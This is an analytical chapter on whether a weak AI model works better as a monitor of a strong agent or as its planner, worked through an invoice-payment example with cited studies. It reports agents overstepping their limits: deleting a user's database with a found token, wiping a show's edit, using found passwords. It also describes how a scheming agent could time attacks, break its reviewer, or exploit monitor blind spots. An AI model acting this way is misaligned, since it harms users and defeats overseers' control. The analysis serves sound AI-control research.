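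Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, described the incident from Railway's side. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to the user's entire account. It decided, without being told to delete anything, that deleting a database was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo a storage deletion, but programs calling Railway's interface got no such delay. The deletion also made the backups appear to be gone, but Railway had separate copies and later recovered all the data. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

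That change reduced the loss from a mistake (H in the formulas) but not any agent's probability of making one (p). If the invoice firm held every payment for 48 hours and staff caught 90% of the planner's errors in that time, five bad payments would go out instead of 50, and the loss would fall from $1,000,000 to $100,000. Staff would probably catch a smaller share of a hostile agent's payments, since it would have chosen them to look normal to people as well.

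Some losses have no such window. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (2026) described an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

Expected loss is a poor guide in cases like this because it treats 50 losses of $20,000 as equal to one loss of $1,000,000. A firm that loses $20,000 at a time can notice the pattern after the third or fourth bad payment and take the planner out of service. A firm that loses $1,000,000 at once has no earlier losses to learn from and may go out of business. A hostile agent could exploit this difference by behaving well until it could send all its bad payments in one afternoon.

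### People who take over from automation

A firm would expect its staff to step in when the small model failed. Psychologists who study automation have found that people may be worse at this when the automation has been doing more. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) defends the idea, which rests largely on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments from the same group.

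The experiments compared different degrees of automation of the same task. The degree was higher if the automation took over a later stage of the work or did more within a stage. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and performance. More automation tended to go with better routine performance when the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but with worse performance after it had broken down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine).

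The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. The researchers suggested that people who still choose the actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, so they cope better when the automation fails. The −0.90 deserves caution because it appears to come from only the two experiments that measured performance after a failure.

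*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the idea with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the system assisting the operators kept working. The study also included only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their own meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they called its relevance there an open question. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their sceptical conclusion.

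The experiments apply directly to the invoice firm's staff and only indirectly to its models. None measured how often an automated planner chooses wrongly or how well one model catches another's mistakes. A language model also doesn't get out of practice after a quiet month the way a clerk might.

The results also do not favour version A over version B, because both automate the selection of payments. In version A, the strong agent does it. If staff become less familiar with the work when a machine chooses for them, this will happen in both versions. The results instead favour an arrangement in which a small model flags odd invoices and staff decide what to pay. For either version, they suggest that a firm should not set H on the assumption that people who have watched a machine make good payments for a year could take over smoothly on the day it stops.

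### When the monitor causes the damage

The monitor's formula covers two kinds of failure, a missed bad payment and a false alarm. It does not cover failures like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was caused by a faulty update to the company's Falcon sensor. The sensor is a program that watches computers for signs of attack and can block malicious software. The update was meant to help it recognise new kinds of attack.

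CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a type of detection rule that defined 21 input fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values. The company had introduced this rule type in February 2024. It caused no trouble for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules in July had a specific pattern there. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows.

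CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked every update before release, approved the faulty rule because it was built on the same mistaken assumption, that the sensor would receive 21 inputs. The company's other tests missed the fault because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike said it had released the update because of the earlier tests, its trust in the validator and the success of previous releases. It did not send the update to a small group of machines first, which would have limited the damage.

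A shared assumption of this kind can undo much of a monitor's value. Suppose that five of the honest agent's ten bad invoices come from a misreading of contracts that the reviewer also makes. The reviewer misses all five and catches 80% of the rest. Six bad payments now go out instead of two, at a cost of $120,000. If the firm had measured the detection rate on forgeries its staff wrote, it would still believe the rate was 80%. The risk is greater when the two models have similar training, because they are more likely to misread the same things.

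The outage resulted from an accidental error, not an attack. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reported that a third-party review had confirmed that attackers could not exploit the fault. Testing still missed the error because the tests did not resemble what the company later released.

The damage was so great because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the entire machine. CrowdStrike gives good reasons for putting it there. The same access lets the sensor monitor activity across the whole system, stop malicious programs as they start, and begin running before an attacker's software does.

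Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found network disruptions that coincided with the update at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based services examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care. The study counted disrupted services and did not show how many patients were harmed.

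A monitor can also stop a service without crashing the computers it protects. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a large outage on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file by filling it with duplicate entries, and Cloudflare's system for detecting automated visitors depended on that file. Cloudflare reported that no attack was involved. ThousandEyes (2025), which tracks internet outages, found that requests failed when the detection system tried to evaluate them. Visitors saw an error page because their requests had to pass through this monitor, which had stopped working.

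In the invoice firm, such a failure would amount to a false alarm on every payment. If the reviewer broke down and the firm held all 10,000 payments at $50 each, the cost would be about $500,000, or eleven times the usual $45,000. If this happened in one batch out of ten, the average cost of version A would roughly double.

The firm could instead let payments through whenever the reviewer gives no answer. With an honest agent, this would be cheaper, because the ten bad payments would cost $200,000. With the hostile agent, all 100 bad payments would go out and cost $2 million, and the agent would have a reason to make the reviewer break down.

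## How well small models plan for larger ones

The $1,000,000 loss in version B depended on an invented error rate and on the assumption that a small model plans worse than a strong one. Researchers have tested that assumption on real models, with mixed results. A larger model did worse on maths problems when small models gave it instructions for solving them. But small models trained to divide work among larger ones have outscored those larger models on several benchmarks.

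### Plans that made a stronger model worse

*Efficient LLM Collaboration via Planning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) split each task between two models. The planner read a maths problem and wrote one or two sentences on how to approach it, and the executor used this guideline to solve the problem. The researchers tried every pairing of three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama-3B and Llama-1B, which have about three billion and one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table gives the percentage of problems each executor solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

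| Planner | GPT-4o-mini as executor | Llama-3B as executor | Llama-1B as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 42.8 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 53.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3B | 70.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama-1B | 69.6 | 32.8 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with its own plan than with none, and worse with a plan from either Llama model. GPT-4o-mini's plans helped both smaller models a great deal. The paper's text attributes Llama-1B's 36.4% to plans by Llama-3B, but the table shows that Llama-1B reached only 26.0% with those plans.

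The fall from 73.8% to 70.6% is 16 problems out of 500, and chance could explain part of it. The fall for Llama-3B is harder to attribute to chance, because it solved 50 fewer problems with Llama-1B's plans than it did alone. GPT-4o-mini may have lost less because it could often find the answer despite a poor guideline. The payment software in version B can't make up for a bad plan in this way, because it pays whatever the planner decides.

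The content of the plan also mattered. When Llama-1B wrote a guideline for itself, it solved 23.2% of the problems, fewer than it solved with no plan. When it wrote only the goal, meaning what the solution had to achieve, it solved 30.2%. It could apparently write a useful goal even though it was bad at prescribing a method.

Lee and colleagues used these findings to build a system called COPE, in which the small model tries each problem first. If its answers disagree too much, the large model writes a plan for the small one to carry out, and if that fails too, the large model solves the problem itself. With a small model of 2.4 billion parameters, COPE solved 75.8% of MATH-500, against 75.2% for GPT-4o alone, and cut the bill for the paid model by almost half. The large model never works from the small model's plan, so this is close to the opposite of version B.

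### A planner trained to delegate

Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) got a much better result from a small planner in *ToolOrchestra*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to solve tasks by calling tools, including web search, a code interpreter and stronger language models such as GPT-5. The trained model, Orchestrator, reasons about the task, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this for up to 50 turns.

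The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the attempts that scored above average more likely. The score, or reward, was:

reward = preferences · results, if the attempt solved the task

reward = 0, if it did not

"Results" is a list of numbers recording whether the attempt succeeded, how much money and time it took, and how often it called each tool. Su and colleagues rescaled each number to run from 0 for the worst attempt in the batch to 1 for the best. For tool calls, the scale runs from fewest to most. "Preferences" is a list of weights between 0 and 1 for how much the user cares about each item, and the dot means multiplying each result by its weight and adding up the products. Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0, and some attempts in the batch fail. If they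 succeed, the cheapest attempt scores 1.5 and the most expensive scores 1. Every failed attempt scores 0.

Su and colleagues tested the result on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam asks very difficult academic questions, FRAMES asks questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench sets customer-service tasks for a telecom company, a shop and an airline. In the table, scores are percentages, and cost is the average per task on the first two benchmarks.

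| Planner | Can call other models | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | no | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
| Orchestrator | yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | no | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |

Orchestrator scored about two points higher than GPT-5 on each test, at less than a third of the cost. The lead on τ²-Bench is doubtful, because OpenAI reported 84.2% for GPT-5 and Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure. Even so, a model that solved under 5% of the exam questions with ordinary tools could direct stronger models well enough to match one of the best systems of 2025.

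Most of that improvement came from access to stronger models, which alone raised the untrained Qwen3-8B from 4.7% to 30.6% on the exam. Training added another 6.5 points. GPT-5 got worse when it could delegate, because it passed much of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. Solving problems and assigning them are evidently different skills, and a small model can be better than a much larger one at assigning them.

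### How often the small model hands over the work

The untrained Qwen3-8B did well mainly by relying on GPT-5. In a preliminary test, Su and colleagues gave it 300 exam questions and a choice of four models to call, and told it to get the best results at the lowest cost. It handed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases. Across the three benchmarks, it called GPT-5 an average of 6.0 times per task.

After training, the average fell to 1.6 calls per task, though on τ²-Bench Orchestrator still called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. The reward contained no term for independence. Orchestrator learned to call GPT-5 less because GPT-5 was expensive, and the researchers varied the prices during training so that Orchestrator would adapt to them. If the price of GPT-5 fell, Orchestrator would presumably call it more often again. That would not matter to a firm that only wanted to save money, but a firm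 that chose version B to keep decisions away from a strong model would lose some of that protection.

A newer system shows a similar preference for well-known models. In *Uno-Orchestra*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter planner to divide tasks among nine commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They hid the models' names behind labels such as "worker 1", so the planner had to learn from results which worker was good at what. When they let an earlier version of the planner see the names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each subject area, while the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82.

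Cui and colleagues also measured how much of their planner's success came from training, keeping the same workers available throughout. The untrained planner solved an average of 48.1% of tasks across 13 benchmarks. Training on 61,201 examples of successful planning by a stronger system raised this to 61.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 77.0%. On SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software faults, the score rose from 42.0% to 81.8%. They compared the planner mostly with other systems for dividing up work, so the results are better evidence of the value of training than of whether the planner beats its best worker.

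### Assigning work and dictating a method

Training is only one reason these planners did better than the Llama models. They were also larger, could react to what their workers produced, and did a different job. The Llama models had to describe how to solve a problem they often could not solve themselves, while Orchestrator had to decide which worker should handle it.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of this second job. The Conductor, a seven-billion-parameter model built at the Japanese company Sakana AI, writes a complete plan of up to five steps before any other model starts work. For each step, it writes an instruction, names the model that will follow it, and lists the earlier answers that model may read. In one example, the task was to count certain stretches of a list of numbers.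 The Conductor assigned one model to develop an efficient algorithm and a second to program it, without specifying what the algorithm should be.

The Conductor beat all of its workers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on all seven benchmarks in the main comparison. It averaged 77.3%, against 74.8% for GPT-5, the best worker. To test whether this advantage came simply from making several calls to strong models, Nielsen and colleagues let each worker revise its answer up to five times, with the workers' reasoning kept to a minimum. On four benchmarks, the Conductor averaged 72.4% with only about three steps per task, while the best self-revising worker averaged 64.5%.

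A Conductor with three billion parameters learned to pick the same workers as the larger one but scored lower on coding, which Nielsen and colleagues attributed to its less skilful instructions. Cui and colleagues also found that a planner with four billion parameters almost matched their larger one after learning from examples but gained less from reinforcement learning. The gap was widest on tasks that required using tools and acting over many steps, which are the most like paying invoices.

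The Conductor also learned to delegate the planning. For its best coding results, it had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final program. This is a sensible way to get correct code, but a small planner in version B that did the same with its invoices would hand the decisions back to the strong model.

A planner that only assigns work must still choose between its workers' answers when they disagree. Zhang and Yao (2026), in *OrchSLM*, studied that choice without any planning. Seven small models answered each question separately, and a fixed rule picked one of the answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, at least one model gave the right answer 78.5% of the time, but the best rule picked it only 43.3% of the time. This gap makes the rule look worse than it is, because GPQA questions have four options, and seven models guessing at random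 would include the right one about 87% of the time. MMLU-Pro is a better example because it has up to ten options per question. At least one model gave the right answer 84.2% of the time, and the best rule picked it 64.0% of the time.

Adding models usually stopped helping after the third or fourth. Further models sometimes contributed a correct answer, but they also added agreement on wrong ones. Nielsen and colleagues saw a related failure in a system that merged the answers of all seven workers. It scored 38.6% on a coding benchmark where GPT-5 alone scored 57.5%, partly because wrong answers from weaker models misled it.

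### Inconsistent and systematic errors

A firm that uses a small planner would want to know whether its mistakes are scattered or always the same. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking models the same questions over and over, usually at least 30 times each. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong option every time. Variance is the inconsistent part, as when it picks a different option on each attempt. The researchers calculated the share of the error that came from variance. A share of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a share of 1 means its failures follow no pattern.

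In the researchers' tests on exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the inconsistent share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the rise, because longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

The effect of size was less uniform. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, the share of errors that were inconsistent fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The share also rose with size in an artificial task, where the researchers trained models to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. Hägele and colleagues did not test models that plan for others, but these results hint that a small planner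 could make more errors than a large one on long, hard tasks, and that those errors could be somewhat more systematic.

Variance and bias need different remedies. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number and left the bias unchanged. Suppose the small planner has a 0.5% chance of getting any invoice wrong, independently on each attempt. If the firm asks it three times and pays only what at least two answers agree on, the expected number of bad payments in 10,000 falls from 50 to fewer than one. But if 25 of the 50 errors are invoices that the planner misreads every time, the firm still makes those 25 bad payments, because all three answers agree on them.

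Repetition also helps less on invoices where the planner is close to guessing. If it gets an invoice wrong half the time and always makes the same mistake, the majority of three answers is also wrong half the time. The firm could have its staff check every invoice on which the answers differ, much as COPE uses the larger model when the small one's answers disagree. That would catch many inconsistent errors, but none that the planner makes every time.

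Averaging several answers requires the firm to collect them before it acts. A planner can decide three times whether to pay an invoice and then pay once, but it cannot send a supplier three versions of an order to see which turns out best. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because their effects usually cannot be reversed.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

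Orchestrator failed about one in five tasks on τ²-Bench, and the small planner in the invoice example would have to make fewer than one bad payment in 4,400 to match version A. The comparison is unfair to small planners, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks and most invoices are routine. The larger problem is that the scores count failures without measuring how much harm those failures do.

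In the customer-service tasks that Su and colleagues generated for training, an attempt succeeded only if the database ended up in the right state. Cancelling the wrong order and doing nothing both counted as failures and earned zero, so a planner with even a 1% chance of success had a higher expected reward if it tried than if it stopped.

A bad payment costs the invoice firm $20,000, while holding a good invoice costs it $50. The firm should therefore hold any invoice with more than a 0.25% chance of being bad, because 50/(50 + 20,000) is about 0.0025. A planner trained to treat every unpaid invoice as a failed task would pay almost all of these invoices. The training might raise both the planner's benchmark score and the firm's losses.

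Rewards for saving time and money could make this worse. If a check changes the outcome of one task in a thousand, a planner that always runs it will usually look wasteful next to one that skips it. The firm could correct for this by penalising harmful actions heavily and giving a small reward for asking a person. It would then need a reliable way to recognise harm during training, which is harder than checking an answer against an answer key.

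It is difficult to give a model realistic practice with harmful actions. *CacheRL* (2026) presents a method for training small models to use tools. It lists unintended side effects among the risks of letting a model make real calls during training, so it uses cached results instead. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means the model gets no practice dealing with the consequences of an irreversible deletion or payment.

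Benchmarks that simulate a shop or an airline have the same limit, since the tester can restore the database for the next task. On such a benchmark, losing Grigorev's course platform would count as one failed task, the same as misspelling a name. Small planners can coordinate stronger models well, but these scores don't measure whether the planners recognise the rare step they should not take.

### Training away the weakness

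The results of Su, Cui and Nielsen and their colleagues suggest that training can improve an incompetent planner. But the firm trusted its small model because the model had failed tests of the abilities that scheming requires, and training could give it some of those abilities.

Planning and scheming require some of the same skills. A good planner works out what other models can do, gives them instructions, anticipates failures and adjusts over many steps. A schemer must do similar things with the people who oversee it. The planner in *Uno-Orchestra* learned its workers' strengths without knowing their identities, which is a modest form of learning about other agents from their behaviour. Scheming requires more than this, and the studies measured only success and cost, so they don't show how much the training improves the abilities that matter for scheming.

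Some evidence suggests that the addition could be small. Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on only 960 problems, all with answers that a program could check. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to pick the right tools from very large collections. On one benchmark, it outperformed Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion parameters. Outperforming a model fifty times its size suggests that the training taught a narrow skill. A planner could become very good at choosing among payment tools and still fail every test of deceptive strategy by a wide margin.

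The firm would have to check this on the trained model and repeat the tests after each round of training, because a test result for the original Qwen3-8B is evidence about a different set of parameters. It would also have to expect training to have some unwanted effects. In the example of the hidden names, reinforcement learning unintentionally made the planner favour famous models, with almost no gain in accuracy.

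The pressure to use larger models is more persistent. The planners with three and four billion parameters did worse than those with seven billion, especially on long tasks with tools. A firm whose small planner makes too many mistakes will be tempted to replace it with a larger one, and each increase in size weakens the argument that the planner cannot scheme. A firm using Version A faces the same pressure if the reviewer misses too many forgeries. The more ability either role demands, the sooner the firm will have to replace a weak model in that role.

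## Whether judging an action is easier than choosing one

A weak model can stay useful for longer as a monitor than as a planner if checking an action takes less ability than choosing one. Checking is clearly easier for some problems. Suppose a school has to fit 20 exams into three time slots, and 40 pairs of exams can't share a slot because they have a pupil in common. There are about 3.5 billion ways to assign the slots, and nobody knows a method that quickly solves every large problem of this kind. But anyone can check a finished timetable by making sure that none of the 40 pairs share a slot.

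Mathematicians call this problem graph colouring. The check takes the same 40 steps whoever wrote the timetable, and it gives the right answer even if the checker could never have found a timetable. Some of the work in version A is like this, such as comparing an amount with the contract price, but ordinary software can do that. The firm needs a language model for the remaining questions, such as whether a vague delivery record matches what the contract promised. The case for a weak monitor assumes that language models, too, find it easier to check an answer than to produce one.

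### GPT-4 as a judge of its own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran an early test of this assumption in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 graph colouring problems, an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, and Blocksworld, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. They also used a version of Blocksworld with the familiar words replaced by unrelated ones. GPT-4 proposed an answer and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with its own criticism in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another condition, ordinary software checked the answers, and GPT-4 received only a verdict of right or wrong. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

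| Task | First answer | GPT-4 as judge | Software as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 |

GPT-4's own judgement helped in Blocksworld and made results worse in the other three tasks. In graph colouring, it rejected 357 of 382 wrong answers (a detection rate of 93.5%) but also 113 of 118 correct ones (a false alarm rate of 95.8%), so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. Its criticisms often cited connections that did not exist in the graph.

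GPT-4 is several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment still shows that a problem can be easy for a program to check but hard for a language model, because the model may not carry out the steps that make checking easy.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied checking on a larger scale. They had each of 15 models solve problems and check solutions from all 15 without an answer key. Most were open models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The more than 4,400 problems covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

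Checkers missed more mistakes when a stronger model had made them, even though none of the models was trying to deceive the checker. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other errors that were easy to spot. A stronger model might overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the wrong answer looked well argued.

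This matters when the invoice firm upgrades its agent. Suppose the old agent makes ten bad proposals and the reviewer catches 68% of them, so about three get through. If the new agent makes five but the reviewer catches 17%, about four get through. At these rates, the upgrade would have to cut bad proposals by more than 60% for fewer of them to reach the bank.

The difficulty of the problem, by contrast, mainly affected whether checkers recognised correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey that also reports the fall from 68% to 17%, says checkers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. Zhou and colleagues found one reason in the checkers' written reasoning. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and on hard problems 39.1% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in their own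 solution. A checker that works this way has to produce an answer first, so checking is no easier for it than solving the problem.

Better problem-solvers were generally better checkers, but this did not hold at the extremes. On hard maths problems, checkers' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o was little better as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. With either model, filtering out rejected answers raised the share of correct ones by at most ten percentage points. This is weak evidence for choosing a small monitor, because the smaller model kept up only where neither model helped much.

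Training also affects whether checking is easier. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which models that had learned invented facts could verify them better than state them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The paper also cites work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

A small judge does better when a reliable procedure does the checking. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested whether language models could tell when an agent had deceived its user. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and small judges did worst. With formal checks added, a judge with seven billion parameters stayed above 90% accuracy even on agents with 72 billion. This gives the invoice firm a reason to turn as many questions as possible into rules that a program can test.

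### Small reviewers and permission

Judging whether an action is authorised may be a better test for version A than judging whether a maths answer is right. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems. The correct verdicts came from the systems' own software, which allowed 767 of the requests and forbade 448.

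Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of the requests, approving one forbidden request and refusing ten lawful ones. Its only wrong approval let a user named Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B was correct on 69.4% and approved 261 forbidden requests, so it caught at most 42% of them. Size may not explain the whole gap, because the study's standard set-up let only the larger model reason before answering. Still, a 27-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the result suggests that a fairly weak model can judge permissions well if it is given the policy and all the evidence.

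Jing and colleagues also showed how a detection rate can mislead. In a separate test with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests, they asked Qwen3.5-9B to give its findings in a structured format. In one run, no forbidden action went through, a detection rate of 100%. But 58 of the 80 forbidden actions were stopped only because the software could not read the model's reply, and only ten lawful actions went through. When the researchers forced the model to use a valid format, the detection rate was still 100%, and 71 lawful actions went through.

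Adding a second reviewer does not always help either. When Jing and colleagues placed OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to agree, Safeguard removed the one wrong approval but also vetoed 171 lawful requests.

### What the reviewer cannot see

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested approvers that lacked some of the evidence they needed. A coding agent may propose a command such as "make clean", whose effects depend on a file in the project. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code. An approver that sees only the command cannot tell which it will do.

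Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, and paired each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. They varied what the approver could see. In one condition, their system first ran the command in an isolated copy of the project, recorded what changed, and showed the approver a short report. If the approver refused, the system restored the copy. The table shows how many dangerous tasks ended in harm and how many safe twins had the necessary command blocked.

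| What the approver sees | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Weaker approver, conversation | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker approver, conversation and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

The full conversation made the approver more suspicious of everything, including the safe twins. Seeing the commands' effects let it tell the safe commands from the harmful ones. The weaker approver also stopped blocking most safe commands once it saw the effects, but it did not prevent more harm. The rise from 25.5% to 33.3% is only eight tasks, which chance could explain. Even so, the result is discouraging for a small monitor, because better evidence did not help it refuse harmful actions.

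The invoice firm could show its reviewer what the ledger would look like after a payment but could not try out the payment itself. Wu and colleagues point out that restoring a copy cannot undo effects outside it, so they blocked network access during the trial run.

Some harm appears only over many steps. If the firm has $500,000 in the bank and the agent proposes 60 valid payments of $10,000, each payment is correct but together they overdraw the account. If the firm gives the reviewer a running total, the reviewer can catch the problem at the fifty-first payment. By then, the firm might have done better to pay different suppliers first, and working out which ones is the planner's job.

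Omissions are harder still. The reviewer cannot add a payment that the agent never proposed, such as the insurance premium on the warehouse, and it may not notice that one is missing. Software could detect the gap if the firm kept a complete list of bills due. Without one, the reviewer would have to work out what a good agent would have proposed. In the experiments described so far, the checker always had an answer or an action to judge, so they do not measure this ability.

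Other decisions have no agreed test. Two experienced managers could disagree about whether the firm should pay a disputed invoice to keep a valuable supplier. Stechly and colleagues avoided tasks such as creative writing because nobody can score a verdict on them objectively, and Zhou and colleagues also used only questions with definite answers. Their error rates therefore come from questions where checking is most likely to be easy.

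### Moving the threshold

Many monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the system holds any action that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. The following values are invented and assume that 100 of 10,000 proposed payments are harmful.

| Hold payments scoring above | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Harmful payments missed | Harmless payments held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
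| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% | 60 | about 10 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 0.5% | 35 | about 50 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1% | 20 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 5% | 8 | 495 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 30% | 1 | 2,970 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 12 more harmful payments and holds 396 more harmless ones, or 33 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.1 catches seven more but holds about 354 more harmless payments for each. Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes and how many payments staff can examine. If they can examine only 200 per batch, the firm cannot set the threshold far below 0.5, where the reviewer already flags 179.

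An ROC curve plots a monitor's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve, while a better model or better evidence can raise the whole curve. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, observed effects raised the curve for the main approver, which made fewer errors of both kinds than it did with the conversation alone. *Checking the Checkers* reports a theoretical result that the accuracy a system can reach with an imperfect checker depends on the strict end of the checker's curve, where it accepts almost nothing that is wrong. Small-scale measurements do not predict how a checker will perform there.

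A language model may also give different verdicts on the same action. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) asked three models to judge each of 150 cases five times, at the setting that makes their output least random. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. Jing is an independent researcher and the paper has not been peer reviewed, but a firm could easily repeat this measurement on its own reviewer. Inconsistency matters most when an agent can resubmit a refused action, because it may eventually get a bad payment approved without changing it.

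### Error rates of a monitor in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a monitor that many programmers now use. In auto mode, a model reviews the riskier actions of the coding agent Claude Code in place of the user. The first stage makes a yes-or-no decision on whether to block each action, without reasoning first, and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions and can allow them. The reviewer at the time was Sonnet 4.6, a fairly capable model.

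| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions. It can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed, and it raises the miss rates by releasing some that should have been held.

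The column for overeager actions covers cases in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had allowed, for instance by using a password it found. Anthropic collected 52 of these from employees' real sessions. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

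Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. It also hides the results of earlier actions, which may contain planted instructions. The reviewer therefore cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. Showing it this material lowered its performance on the overeager cases. Showing it only the agent's actions, without the user's requests, produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

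These rates depend heavily on the cases chosen. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0% of unsafe actions, partly because edits to files inside the project never reach the reviewer.

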